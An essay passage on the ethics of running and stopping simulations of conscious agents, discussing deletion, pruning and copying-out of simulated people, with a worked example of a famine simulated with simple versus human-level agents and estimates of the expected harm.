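Agents would not feel their simulation stop abruptly, but they would all lose the rest of their lives. Most people think that loss is part of what makes death bad, though stopping a run would harm nobody if death were bad only because of the pain and fear it brings. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill even Vulcans, his imagined conscious beings who feel no pleasure and so would lose none by dying. On views like these, a simulator who deletes a world of eight billion conscious agents just before they build AGI has killed eight billion people.

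Saving a simulated world before stopping it helps its inhabitants only if someone eventually restarts it. Otherwise, they are no better off than if it had been deleted. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, continuing the run would be about a thousand times cheaper after 25 years.

Pruning ineffective worlds, as Cannell proposes, kills nobody if those worlds have no living agents, but a world could also be ineffective because its agents learn too slowly, and pruning it would kill them. He also suggests copying agents out at the end, including the dead, which would save some of them. He expects that letting the copied agents judge the winner's world would take little compute compared with a full run, but giving them all a lasting home would take more.

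To copy dead agents out of the simulation, the simulator must have saved them while they were alive. It could use less memory by storing only the starting conditions and recreating the agents later from an exact rerun, but that might put everyone through the same suffering again. Someone who thinks a copy is a different person will say the original still died.

Christiano considers whether moving people between worlds would be a moral catastrophe, since they might prefer to stay in their own universe. He doubts it, because the move avoids a risk of extinction and small differences between the worlds probably matter little. He also asks how we know that our own history and sky aren't fake. These reasons are strongest for a whole civilization that moves together and keeps its families and customs. A farmer whom Cannell copied out alone might see the move differently, so the simulator should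 ask first where it can.

### One famine, simulated twice

Imagine a study of whether famine kills fewer people under a central government than in two independent provinces. Each province has 1,000 households, and each household needs ten sacks of grain a year. A drought leaves the east with four sacks per household, while the west harvests fourteen.

In one version, the households are simple agents that eat, store grain and pay taxes by fixed rules. If the provinces are independent and the west keeps its grain, the east can feed only 400 of its 1,000 households, and the other 600 starve. If a government sends the west's surplus of 4,000 sacks east, it saves another 400 and 200 starve. If a quarter of that shipment rots on the way, 300 starve.

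The researchers can run millions of variants like this and learn how roads, granaries and rationing rules affect the number of deaths. That could be useful to a real government even though the agents can't think. Saad makes a similar point about models of nuclear winter, which could help people recover from a nuclear winter whether or not the models have conscious inhabitants. Each agent here is only a few numbers, so there is almost no risk that it suffers. A more likely problem is that the researchers will mistake an assumption for a finding, because they wrote the rule that makes the west give up its grain.

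If the agents were human-level, the west might refuse. Farmers could hide their harvest, officials could sell it, and the hungry could overthrow the government. The researchers would learn whether a union of provinces can survive its first famine, and whether elected leaders send help sooner than kings do.

With five people in each household and 200 to 600 households starving per run, a thousand runs would starve one to three million simulated people. If there is a 10% chance that they suffer as much as real people would, the expected harm equals that of starving 100,000 to 300,000 real people.

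The researchers could reduce this by first using the simple agents to find out which decisions matter most. They could then run the human-level agents only as far as the vote on sending the grain, and end the drought with heavy rain as soon as the votes are in. They would learn whether the west is willing to share. To learn whether the government would survive a year of hunger, they would have to let the famine continue.
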